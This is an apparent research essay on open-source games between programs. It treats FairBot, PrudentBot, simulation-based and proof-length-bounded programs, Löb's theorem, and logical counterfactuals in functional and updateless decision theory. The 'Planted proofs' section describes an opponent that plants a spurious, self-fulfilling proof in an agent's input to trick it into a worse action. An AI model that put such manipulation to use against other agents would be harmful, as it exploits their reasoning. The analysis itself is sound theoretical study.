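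CooperateBot never defects, so "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true exactly when DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. This is □X → X, where X is "DIMCID defects", so by Löb's theorem the system proves X, and DIMCID defects. Its designer gets 5, but the program defects because of a proof that CooperateBot will defect if DIMCID cooperates, which is spurious in the sense explained earlier. Against a copy of itself, DIMCID defects for the same reason, and each designer gets 1.

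The important difference between CIMCIC and DIMCID is the move each makes when it finds its proof. CIMCIC cooperates, so the "if" part of its conditional is true. DIMCID defects, so the "if" part of its conditional is false, and the conditional is true whatever the opponent does.

On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggests a program that instead cooperates if it can prove "if this program defects, the opponent defects". Two copies cooperate, again because both halves of the conditional are the same sentence. But the program can also easily prove the conditional about DefectBot, which always defects, so it cooperates with DefectBot. DefectBot's designer then gets 5, so two copies of the program are not an equilibrium.

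*AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a program that in effect combines both conditionals. It cooperates if it finds a proof that it returns the same move as its opponent. The moves are the same exactly when "if this program cooperates, so does the opponent" and "if this program defects, so does the opponent" are both true. Slepnev wanted programs with very different origins to be able to cooperate, so he used Löb's theorem instead of requiring identical code.

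In the comments, a reader objected that this rule has no consistent answer against an opponent that always defects. If the program defects, the two moves match, and a match is supposed to make it cooperate. The reply is that the program cooperates only if it can prove the moves match. If it found a proof and cooperated, the moves would differ and the proof would be wrong. So it finds no proof and defects. The moves then match, but the program can't prove this, because it would have to rely on its own proof system being sound, which that system cannot prove.

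CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is a harder test. Against it, "both return the same move" is equivalent to "Slepnev's program cooperates", so the program cooperates if it can prove that it cooperates. Slepnev poses this case as a warm-up puzzle in the same post, and by Löb's theorem the program does cooperate. Its designer gets 3, but would get 5 by replacing it with a program that always defects. The counterfactual "if this program defected, CooperateBot would defect" is false. The program has nevertheless proved the corresponding material conditional, which is true because the program does not defect.

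### PrudentBot's question about DefectBot

FairBot, CIMCIC and Slepnev's program all cooperate with CooperateBot, which costs their designers 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both. The payoffs for the designer of the row program are:

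| Own program | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program in every column. With the probabilities from the earlier example, it averages 2.4, compared with 2 for FairBot. It also removes one source of instability, because a designer who switches to CooperateBot loses nothing against FairBot but loses 3 against PrudentBot.

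PrudentBot tests what its opponent would do if it faced DefectBot instead of PrudentBot. This counterfactual changes the program that the opponent reads. The opponent's code specifies what it returns when it reads DefectBot's text, so PrudentBot doesn't need to suppose that its own code returns D.

PrudentBot uses a different formal system for each of its two proofs. It uses Peano Arithmetic (PA) to prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, one must prove that FairBot's search fails, meaning that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove this, but PA can't, because that would amount to PA proving its own consistency. Once FairBot passes this test, the two programs are in the same position as two FairBots, and Löb's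 theorem shows that they cooperate. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind needs some third program to test against. Take a program X whose move depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's move against X. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, and PA can prove that it does. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X has the same information about both opponents, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too. Telling the two apart requires information about what they do against some other program.

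However, DefectBot is only a stand-in for "what if this program had defected?", and testing against it can be misleading. An opponent that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everything else passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns 3. Against the same opponent, DefectBot with an extra comment in its code would earn 5.

Whether a program should defect against CooperateBot is also debatable. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't. Nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Oesterheld agrees about inanimate objects but is less sure about opponents that a strategic designer has chosen. Such a designer might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that cooperates only with programs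 that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the second program. This is a reason to consider what else the designer might have submitted, which again means imagining one program replaced by another.

### Provability and counterfactuals

Barasz and colleagues remark that the problem "deals in counterfactuals" and add that the structure of provability gives "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". This seems to conflict with what their programs compute. FairBot proves a fact about the game it is playing, and PrudentBot proves the same kind of fact plus one about a game that its opponent could play against DefectBot.

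The remark makes more sense as a description of what their mathematics lets a designer do. They describe each program by a formula about what is provable. FairBot's formula, for example, is

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

The moves of two programs defined by formulas provably depend only on those formulas, and an algorithm can compute the moves. A designer can replace one formula with another and see how both moves change, which is the counterfactual about changing the program.

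The formula shows how FairBot treats different programs, giving C if X's cooperation is provable and D if it isn't. We would need a further argument to read it as a claim about what FairBot would do if one particular program X cooperated, and what it would do if X defected. □ means "provable", and a program can cooperate without any proof that it does. Also, once X is a particular program, only one of the two cases is possible. Barasz and colleagues don't give such an argument, and their theorems don't need one.

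*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes programs such as FairBot, which make their move depend on a prediction of the other's move, from agents that choose an action for its expected consequences. The essay recommends giving a proof-searching module a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference, because the module may find proofs of more than one self-fulfilling prediction. The designer's preferences would then guide the search, but the module would still be searching for a true prediction.

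### Running the opponent

Proving anything about an opponent can be hard when its code is difficult to analyse, as with a large neural network. A program can instead run the opponent. The obvious approach is to run it with the program's own source code as input and copy the result, but two programs that did this would call each other forever.

Oesterheld's program avoids an endless chain of simulations by cooperating, with a small probability e, without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it gives its own code to the opponent's program as input, runs that program, and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each run has probability e of stopping the chain and otherwise starts another run inside it. On average there are (1 − e)/e nested runs, or 9 if e is 0.1. The last run cooperates and every run above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

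Whether this is an equilibrium depends on e. Suppose one designer submits some other program, which defects with probability d when it reads the simulating program's code. The simulated run uses its own random numbers, so it also defects with probability d, independently of the real run. The simulating program therefore defects with probability g = (1 − e)d. The average payoff for the designer who switched is

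3(1 − d)(1 − g) + 5d(1 − g) + dg = 3 + 2d − 3g − dg

and substituting for g gives

3 + d[3e − 1 − (1 − e)d].

If e is at most 1/3, the bracket is never positive, so no replacement earns more than 3. If e is greater than 1/3, the bracket is positive for small enough d, so a program that occasionally defects earns more than 3. So two simulating programs form an equilibrium exactly when e is at most 1/3.

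Considering only DefectBot would suggest a looser limit on e. DefectBot has d = 1 and earns 1 + 4e, which exceeds 3 only if e is greater than 1/2. At e = 0.4 it earns 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02. When the simulating program defects, the other designer's payoff falls by 4 if her program is defecting (from 5 to 1) but by only 3 if it is cooperating (from 3 to 0), so the loss is usually 3 for a program that rarely defects.

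The simulating program runs the opponent on its own actual code and copies the resulting move, so it doesn't evaluate its own defection either. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, and it is slightly exploitable. With e = 0.1, DefectBot's designer gets 1.4 and the simulating program's designer gets 0.9.

Programs that simulate and programs that prove things can cooperate with each other. Against the simulating program, CIMCIC has to prove "if CIMCIC cooperates, the simulating program cooperates", which is easy because the simulating program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC. So both cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with the simulating program, by Löb's theorem, but PrudentBot may not. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld considers a version of PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least some given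 probability. The simulating program defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − e. If PrudentBot requires a higher probability, it defects, and the simulating program then cooperates only with probability e.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the limits of simulation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With three players, a program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − e starts 2 − 2e new runs on average. Each new run does the same, so the number of runs keeps growing when e is below 1/2. Their improved program draws a random number that limits how deep its simulations can go, then controls the random numbers it passes to the simulated programs so that each nested run has a lower limit. It also has to store results it has already computed, because its average running time can otherwise be infinite.

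These improved programs can support nearly every outcome that the folk theorem allows, but only if all the programs have access to the same random numbers. A program can use one random number to decide whether to defect in every simulated run at once. If it defects this way with probability q, the others detect it with probability at most q, and detection is independent of whether the program defects in the real game.

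Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate whose program defects three quarters of the time in this way averages more than 10.6 pieces, whatever punishment the others' programs use. They also show that no simulation-based approach achieves the full folk theorem without shared random numbers. Simulation-based programs can still achieve mutual cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma without them, as the calculation with e shows.

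### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still holds under that limit. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch shows that a version of it does. The notation □ₖX means "X has a proof of at most k characters", and X(k) is a statement about the number k. In the simplest case, if the system proves □ₖX(k) → X(k) for all k above some threshold, then it proves X(k) for all k above some threshold, which may be higher.

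FairBot with a proof-length limit of k characters is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Let X(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". A proof of X(k) within k characters would make it true, so the theorem applies, and two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small for such a proof, they both defect. Oesterheld notes that the two programs' limits don't have to be equal, as long as both are high enough.

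The reverse is CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". The same theorem shows that two CupodBots with a high limit prove each other's defection and defect, even though their rule seems friendlier because it gives the opponent the benefit of the doubt.

The proof search could take extremely long. Commenters under Slepnev's post guessed that the proof might be about 10,000 symbols long, while a computer the size of the universe could check every possible proof only up to about 500 symbols. Critch and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that their theorem holds for any search order, so a program that tries the right proof first would finish almost immediately. They leave open the problem of building a practical version that searches intelligently and also works with differently written opponents.

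They also left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, though they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but this symmetry isn't enough to prove the conjecture, because the proof system might not treat C and D alike. For example, a sentence about cooperation could have a shorter proof than the matching sentence about defection.

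Duclaux and colleagues settle the question for a proof system they designed to be symmetric. It adds two symbols to arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The argument has three steps.

1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A search for one sentence therefore succeeds exactly when the search for the exchanged sentence does.
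2. DupocBot and CupodBot run exchanged searches and respond with exchanged moves. Against each other, they must return opposite moves.
3. DupocBot cannot cooperate while its opponent defects, because the system is sound. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

For every limit on proof length, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's designer gets 5 and CupodBot's gets 0. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both searches fail, even though both statements are true.

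Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but this doesn't weaken the results much, because Lean checks every step of each proof. People still have to judge whether the definitions capture the intended game.

Some outcomes remain unknown because a proof that a search fails can be longer than the search's limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of length k or less that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, which means "this program defects" is true but has no proof of length k or less.

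One program's move can depend on whether another program's proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, the opponent's search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the opponent's search failed. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, each designer gets 3. If not, DupocBot's designer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

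PrudentBot faces the same difficulty, because it must prove that FairBot's search fails in order to check what FairBot does against DefectBot. It can use the stronger system PA+1 if proof length is unlimited. Otherwise, according to Duclaux and colleagues, it can only search for longer proofs. Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters, but Critch and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to show this for every program in the class.

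## The view that a running program must ask about its own output

FairBot and PrudentBot never work out what they would earn by defecting, because their designers knew the game would be the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose rules that do well in it. A designer who doesn't know which games her program will play has to submit one that reads the rules of whatever game it is given, works out what each available move would lead to and returns the best move. By the time this program runs, its code is fixed and its opponent has a copy. It can only choose which output to return, so it seems to need to compare its own possible outputs.

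On this view, a designer doesn't have to suppose anything impossible to work out what would happen if she submitted a different program, but the program she submits must then evaluate what would happen if its own output were different.

### The rule of functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the output question a general rule for rational choice. They say an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" They explicitly reject asking what would happen if the agent used a different process. They think arguing that agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement is quite different from arguing that they have no say in what they do. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives nearly the same rule for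 a wider family of theories, in which an algorithm looks for the best logical output of the algorithm that is currently running.

The leading example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who decide in separate rooms. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The agent knows that her twin is reasoning the same way, so they will both reach the same conclusion and act on it. Since cooperating leads to $1,000,000 and defecting to $1,000, she concludes that she should cooperate.

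Two programs can share a decision procedure without having the same text, just as two calculators of different designs can compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both calculators "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. They imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The lesion doesn't compute or predict anyone's decision, so it stays the same when we suppose a different decision, and an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke.

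Suppose a program that follows functional decision theory plays the four programs from the start of this report, and its text differs from all of theirs. The moves of CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot don't depend on what the program returns, since the first two always make the same move and CliqueBot only compares texts. The program therefore defects against all three, earning 5 against CooperateBot and 1 against each of the others. FairBot's move depends on whether there is a proof that the program cooperates. If changing the output also changes whether that proof exists, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so the program cooperates. No program whose text differs from CliqueBot's can do better against any of the four.

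This assumes that FairBot can prove what the program will do, and that the program can carry out the rule despite the open problem of impossible outputs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also raises this problem.

### Asking the designer's question too late

Perhaps the running program could avoid the impossible supposition by answering the program question instead. It would work out which program would do best in its place and copy that program's move. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that this gives correct answers if the environment responds only to what a program does. In an open-source game, though, the opponent can also respond to the program's text.

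Suppose a program, which we'll call SwapBot, computes what CooperateBot and DefectBot would each earn against its opponent, then returns the move of whichever earns more. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates only with the exact text of CooperateBot. CooperateBot would earn 3 against it and DefectBot would earn 1, so SwapBot cooperates. But the opponent reads SwapBot's text and defects, so SwapBot's designer gets 0. Asking the output question leads to a better move here, because the opponent defects against SwapBot's text whatever SwapBot returns, and defecting would therefore earn 1.

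SwapBot also does badly against a copy of itself. It defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so when it faces a copy, it calculates that CooperateBot would earn 0 and DefectBot would earn 1. Both copies defect and earn 1 each, while two copies of a program that followed functional decision theory would earn 3 each.

When a program cooperates with a copy of itself, it is running the code it already has, and the copy makes the same move because it runs the same code. Someone could object that a program that cooperates because its copy will necessarily do the same seems to be choosing the code they both run. But that code exists before the program cooperates, and it produces the cooperation.

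This raises the further objection that a program which only runs its code isn't choosing anything, so decision theory would have nothing to study. Defenders of the view answer that the choosing happens while the code runs. If the code works out what each move would lead to, compares the results and returns the best move, that process is the decision. We can then compare decision theories by how well such processes do.

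I think this reply answers the worry about choice, but the other side is right that we are asking the program question when we compare decision processes by how well they do. The reply also leaves open how to work out what a move would lead to when the code already guarantees that the program won't make it.

Some programs can rewrite themselves, so the premise that a program is stuck with its code has exceptions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that follow various versions of updateless decision theory, which I explain below. But rewriting doesn't help much in an open-source game, because the opponent has already read the original code, including any instructions for changing it.

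### One dollar or ten

LaVictoire's tournament in *Decision Theories* makes the output question hard to avoid, because the programmers don't know which games their programs will play. Each program receives the game's code as well as its opponent's, and the opponent might be the predictor from Newcomb's problem. LaVictoire's first candidate tries to prove what payoff each of its moves would yield and returns the best move.

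LaVictoire shows how this can fail in a game with only one player, who can take either 1 dollar or 10 dollars. We want the program to prove "if I take 1, I get 1" and "if I take 10, I get 10", and then take 10. But it could just as consistently do the following:

1. Prove "I take 1".
2. Prove "if I take 1, I get 1".
3. Prove "if I take 10, I get 0".
4. Take 1.

The program makes no logical error, because line 3 is true as a material conditional. The spurious proof leads the program to the choice that makes the proof valid.

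It is less obvious how the program could prove line 1 before it has decided. Benson-Tilsen explains this with Löb's theorem, using payoffs of 5 and 10, but the argument here uses LaVictoire's payoffs. Suppose that when the program evaluates taking 10, it first looks for a proof that this leads to 0, and that the formal system can prove from the program's code that it searches in this order.

1. Suppose there is a proof that the program takes 1.
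2. Then there is a proof that it doesn't take 10, and so a proof of "if it takes 10, it gets 0".
3. The program finds this proof first, compares 0 with 1 and takes 1.
4. So if there is a proof that it takes 1, it takes 1. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The failure therefore depends on the program's search order. Benson-Tilsen works out what such programs do for every search order. In this game, the program takes 1 dollar if the first payoff it tries for taking 10 is lower than both 1 and the first payoff it tries for taking 1. If it starts with the highest possible payoff for both actions, it takes 10.

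Some simple repairs don't work. LaVictoire considers forbidding the program to prove statements about its own output, but such a statement can be rewritten as a claim about numbers that encode the program, and no program can recognise every such claim. We also can't rely on the program finding genuine proofs before spurious ones, because the genuine proofs aren't guaranteed to be shorter.

### Taking any action proved not to be taken

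Vladimir Nesov suggested a stranger repair. The program first checks whether there is a proof that it doesn't take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). UDT is short for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. An agent that follows it considers each policy it might have, meaning each full rule from observations to actions, and asks how well things would go if its algorithm always followed that policy. Slepnev's version has only one action to choose. It also has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given statement has a proof. It works in three steps:

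1. If there is a proof that the program doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the action provably leads to. If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose this program plays the game with 1 or 10 dollars and the formal system is sound. The system can prove "if it takes 10, it gets 10" from the game's code alone. If it could also prove "if it takes 10, it gets 0", the two together would prove that the program doesn't take 10. The first step would then make the program take 10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no proof of the second conditional. The program finds only the genuine conditionals, so it takes 10.

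The argument also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the program. The program proves that cooperating yields a payoff of 3 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. It can evaluate both options because it can't prove in advance which one it will choose.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because it by design undermines the program's knowledge of itself. The program might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code. In Benson-Tilsen's model, however, only one search order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs turn out to be. It starts with the highest possible payoff for every action, which has the same effect as playing chicken.

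Another option is to have the program take a random action occasionally, say once in a million runs. No action is then impossible, so the program can estimate what tends to happen when it takes each one. But this causes a problem when the program plays a copy of itself. Suppose both copies normally cooperate and their random choices are independent. When one copy defects by accident, the other almost certainly still cooperates, so defecting seems to earn 5 instead of 3, which is the answer causal decision theory gives. To avoid this, the copies must make the same random choices, which requires someone to identify all the copies beforehand.

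### Planted proofs

So far, the program has misled itself, but an opponent who knows how it searches might also be able to mislead it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, Slepnev's pseudonym, 2012) describes a supplier of proofs that does this. The program checks the proof it is given. If the proof is valid and shows that taking some action yields a certain payoff, and that not taking it yields at most that payoff, the program takes the action.

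With LaVictoire's amounts, the supplier searches only for a proof of the statement "if the program takes 1, it gets 1, and if it doesn't take 1, it gets at most 1". If a proof exists, the supplier finds it and hands it over, and the program takes 1. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because its "if" part is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof. The program checks the proof, finds no error and takes 1 dollar when it could have had 10.

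Nesov remarks in the comments that this supplier differs from an ordinary proof search only in that it ignores natural proofs. According to the post, the same thing can happen by accident. If the game does a long calculation before it pays out 10, the natural proof is long because it has to follow that calculation, which the spurious proof can skip. A search that prefers short proofs may then find the spurious one first.

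Programs in an open-source game study each other's code, so an opponent can include a misleading proof in its own. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, LaVictoire suggests guarding against this by having the program prove conditionals about its opponent's move and then read the payoffs from the table. A sound system can't prove anything false about the move the program actually makes. If the program cooperated with a defector, it would therefore have assigned cooperation its true payoff of 0. But the table gives defection at least 1 whatever the opponent does, so the program would have defected instead.

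This precaution stops opponents from exploiting the program, but the program can still defect against its own copy. If it proves that it defects, it can also prove "if I cooperate, the other copy defects". It then assigns 0 to cooperation and 1 to defection, and each designer gets 1 instead of 3. The precaution also requires a reliable payoff table, which the program may not have if the game consists only of code.

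A commenter called gRR tried to build the trap into the game's own code, to catch even a program that searches for the shortest proofs first. LaVictoire treats the attempt as a success, but I think Slepnev was right to question one of its steps in the comments. The step assumes that only one action can be best in the sense above. But when the program takes 1 dollar, the spurious statement "if it takes 10, it gets 100, and if it doesn't take 10, it gets at most 100" is also true.

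### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways to make the output question precise. One adapts the causal graphs that statisticians use, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find an action's effects, you cut the arrows leading into it, set it to a chosen value and follow the arrows leading out. In the logical version, you set the output of an algorithm instead. The moves of two identical programs both depend on the same algorithm, so setting its output to C gives a payoff of 3 and setting it to D gives a payoff of 1.

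Building such a graph is hard because someone has to recognise where the algorithm occurs. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. The opponent's move might also match the program's only some of the time. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that makes the same move as the program with probability 80% and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs used here, cooperating then earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. These numbers follow from the graph only if it shows that the opponent's move depends on both the algorithm and chance.

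Even with the right algorithms in the graph, we need to know how changing one affects the others. The effect may be clear if an opponent's code mentions the program directly. It is much less clear if the opponent relies on a rough model of the program, or if its behaviour happens to be correlated with the program's. The same problem came up earlier with the two differently written FairBots.

The proof-based approach does not need a graph, because the game is a program that contains the players. A proof about the game's payoff therefore covers the copies wherever they are. The procedure is the same as in the earlier example with High, Med and Low, where the search runs from the best outcome to the worst.

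When two copies of the program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the procedure first looks for a proof that one of the actions leads to a payoff of 5. A sound system has no such proof, because the program would act on it and get only 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The procedure then tries 3, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

The same procedure can give bad advice about other programs, as it did for the program that always returns Low, but spurious proofs do no harm when a program uses it to choose its own action. A proof that the program doesn't take some action would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search would stop there. The program would then either take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome.

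This version also needs an oracle, and it handles only games without chance. It can fail when the formal system is too weak to prove what each action leads to, which may happen if other players are searching for proofs about the program. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that reasoning about logical implications is the right way to formalise impossible suppositions, and they leave open whether a satisfactory general method exists.

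### Modal UDT and how to judge it

Modal UDT is a version of the proof-based procedure written in provability logic, the same logic that Barasz and colleagues use for FairBot. Benja Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares proved that for every game whose payoff depends only on the action the program returns, there is a set of true axioms that makes modal UDT do as well as any program could. The result also requires a proof, within the logic, that the payoff depends only on the action.

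If the true payoff of each action is added to the axioms, the program can prove what payoff the best action leads to. It can't prove that any action leads to a higher payoff, because it would then take that action and the proven statement would be false. So it takes the best action, or one equally good. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic can replace the list of payoffs.

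Modal UDT compares its own possible outputs, but the theorem evaluates it using the program question. *Third-person counterfactuals* explains that the test is whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. The researchers first used this test because it seemed easier to analyse, but the post says that the question about the same agent "seems to be what we really care about".

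The theorem doesn't cover most open-source games. CliqueBot responds to a program's text, and FairBot responds to what it can prove about the program. A program that cooperates with FairBot earns 3 if FairBot can prove that it will cooperate, and 0 if FairBot can't.

No similar theorem can cover all the games that depend on what is provable. In two such games, a program answers yes or no. It wins the first if arithmetic proves that it answers yes in that game, and the second if arithmetic proves that it answers no. Each is easy to win with a program that always gives the required answer. But no program that bases its answers only on what is provable can win both, even if its input specifies the game. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable and the program would give the same answer in both games. If arithmetic could prove that the program gives different answers, it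 could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

*Third-person counterfactuals* also tries to judge a program by its own alternatives. Its test is that an action leads to an outcome if there is a proof that taking the action implies the outcome, and no proof that the program doesn't take the action. For the program that always returns Low, this test gives no answer about Med or High, which is better than a wrong answer.

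The test can still go wrong. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a game in which action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5 either way. The program takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

Suppose the program took action 1. Then arithmetic would prove that action 1 leads to 10 and that the program takes action 1. It would therefore prove that the payoff is 10, and so that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff would be 0. This argument is a proof that if the program takes action 1, it gets 0. There is also no proof that the program doesn't take action 1, because such a proof would imply that action 1 leads to 10, and the program would then take it.

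The conditional therefore passes the test, so the program takes action 2 and earns 5. But arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so a program that simply returned action 1 would earn 10.

### Choosing a program by its results

A defender of the designers' view can reply that the designer does not need a theory of impossible suppositions. She wants a program that earns a lot, so she can judge programs by what they earn. In the last example, she can see the failure by comparing 5 with 10, without deciding what action 1 "would have" led to for the original program.

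This reply works for FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Barasz and colleagues can prove how FairBot behaves and the designer can fill in the payoff table. It also works for any list of games the designer knows beforehand, since she can write a separate rule for each.

It even covers some games she has never seen. Suppose each game comes with a payoff table for two players. Her program could use a fixed rule to pick a target pair of moves from the table, play its move from that pair if it proves that the opponent will play the other, and punish the opponent if it finds no such proof. This generalises FairBot without comparing the program's own outputs. However, the opponent's designer must choose a compatible rule, which is the familiar problem of having too many equilibria.

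Games like those in LaVictoire's tournament are harder because they may consist only of code, with predictors or copies of the program hidden inside. To take 10 dollars instead of 1 in an unfamiliar game of this kind, a program needs some way to connect its outputs to payoffs. Modal UDT uses ordinary material conditionals, and the optimality theorem shows that this works whenever the theorem's conditions hold. The designer can rely on the theorem without believing that these conditionals describe what would have happened.

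Outside those conditions, the designer has to judge a program by the games she has tried, and good results in them can mislead her. Slepnev's post gives a variation in which the action with the long calculation yields 0 instead of 10. A program that prefers short proofs may then take the right action because of a spurious proof. It would pass a test on this game but fail when that action yielded 10. To predict how the program will do in other games, she needs to know whether its conditionals match the payoffs or only happened to recommend the right action.

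## The view that a different choice would mean different source code

Jessica Taylor offers two alternatives to logical counterfactuals in an essay. Under the one she prefers, a program that had returned a different move would have had different source code. Evaluating a different move therefore doesn't require a running program to suppose that its own code returns something it does not return. The question of what would follow from a different output becomes a question about what would follow if the program itself were different.

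### The robot that reads its own code

In Taylor's example, a robot learns its own source code, A. It believes it can take either action X or Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed up to the decision and finds that A returns X.

The robot remembers feeling able to take Y, and it wants to agree with its past self. If it could have taken Y, there should be a possible world, with the same laws of physics, where it does. In that world, A returns Y on those observations. But anyone can calculate that A returns X on them, so that world contains a contradiction.

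Taylor complains that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and she thinks that in a sense nobody could. Anyone who reasons about one long enough will derive both that A returns X and that A returns Y, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

A commenter objected that people routinely consider hypothetical situations without trouble, because they keep them separate from their beliefs about the real world. On this view, a hypothetical conflicts with what actually happened but not with itself. Taylor replied that this particular hypothetical does conflict with itself, because we can deduce that A returns X without watching the robot act. The commenter then pointed out that this assumes determinism and perfect knowledge of the code. Taylor answered that people have the most reason to want logical counterfactuals under those conditions, which are also roughly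 the conditions of an open-source game with deterministic programs.

Her own solution distinguishes a policy from the code that implements it. Different programs can implement the same policy, but one program can't implement two policies. If the robot had taken Y after reading "A", its policy would have been different, so its code would have been something other than A, perhaps B. But then it wouldn't have read "A". The robot's mistake was to imagine changing its policy while holding fixed an observation that depends on that policy. Once it corrects this, it no longer needs to imagine a world in which A returns Y.

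### Inferring the code from the choice

A designer who considers submitting p' instead of p can hold everything before the submission fixed, and the submitted code then determines the move. Taylor's robot reasons in the opposite direction: it considers a different policy and infers what its code must have been. Nobody submits B at the moment of choice, and the robot doesn't rewrite itself.

If the robot's code had been B, its programmers must have written B, so something must have been different when they wrote it. Taylor accepts that the supposition requires a different past. She expects the difference to trace back to different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics, or to different facts about which agent the robot is.

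She traces the robot's mistake to an assumption she calls linear interactive causality, that an agent's observations so far depend only on its earlier actions. This assumption is safe for most observations. For example, a road sign is the same whichever way the driver later turns. But when a robot reads its own code, it sees a specification of what it will do next.

Another commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem. Learning "my source code is A" is much like learning that a reliable predictor expects whatever action A returns. An agent that considers acting differently has to imagine a different prediction, just as Taylor's robot has to imagine reading different code. Taylor agreed that the two are similar.

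### Why the robot compares whole policies

Write c(π) for the code that the robot would have if its policy were π. If the robot reads its code correctly, then under policy π it reads c(π) and takes the action

π(c(π)).

Suppose the robot considers the policy "take Y if I read A, and take X if I read anything else". A doesn't implement this policy, because A takes X when it reads its own text. The robot would therefore have some other code, B, and would take X when it reads B, so it ends up imagining that it takes X when it meant to imagine taking Y.

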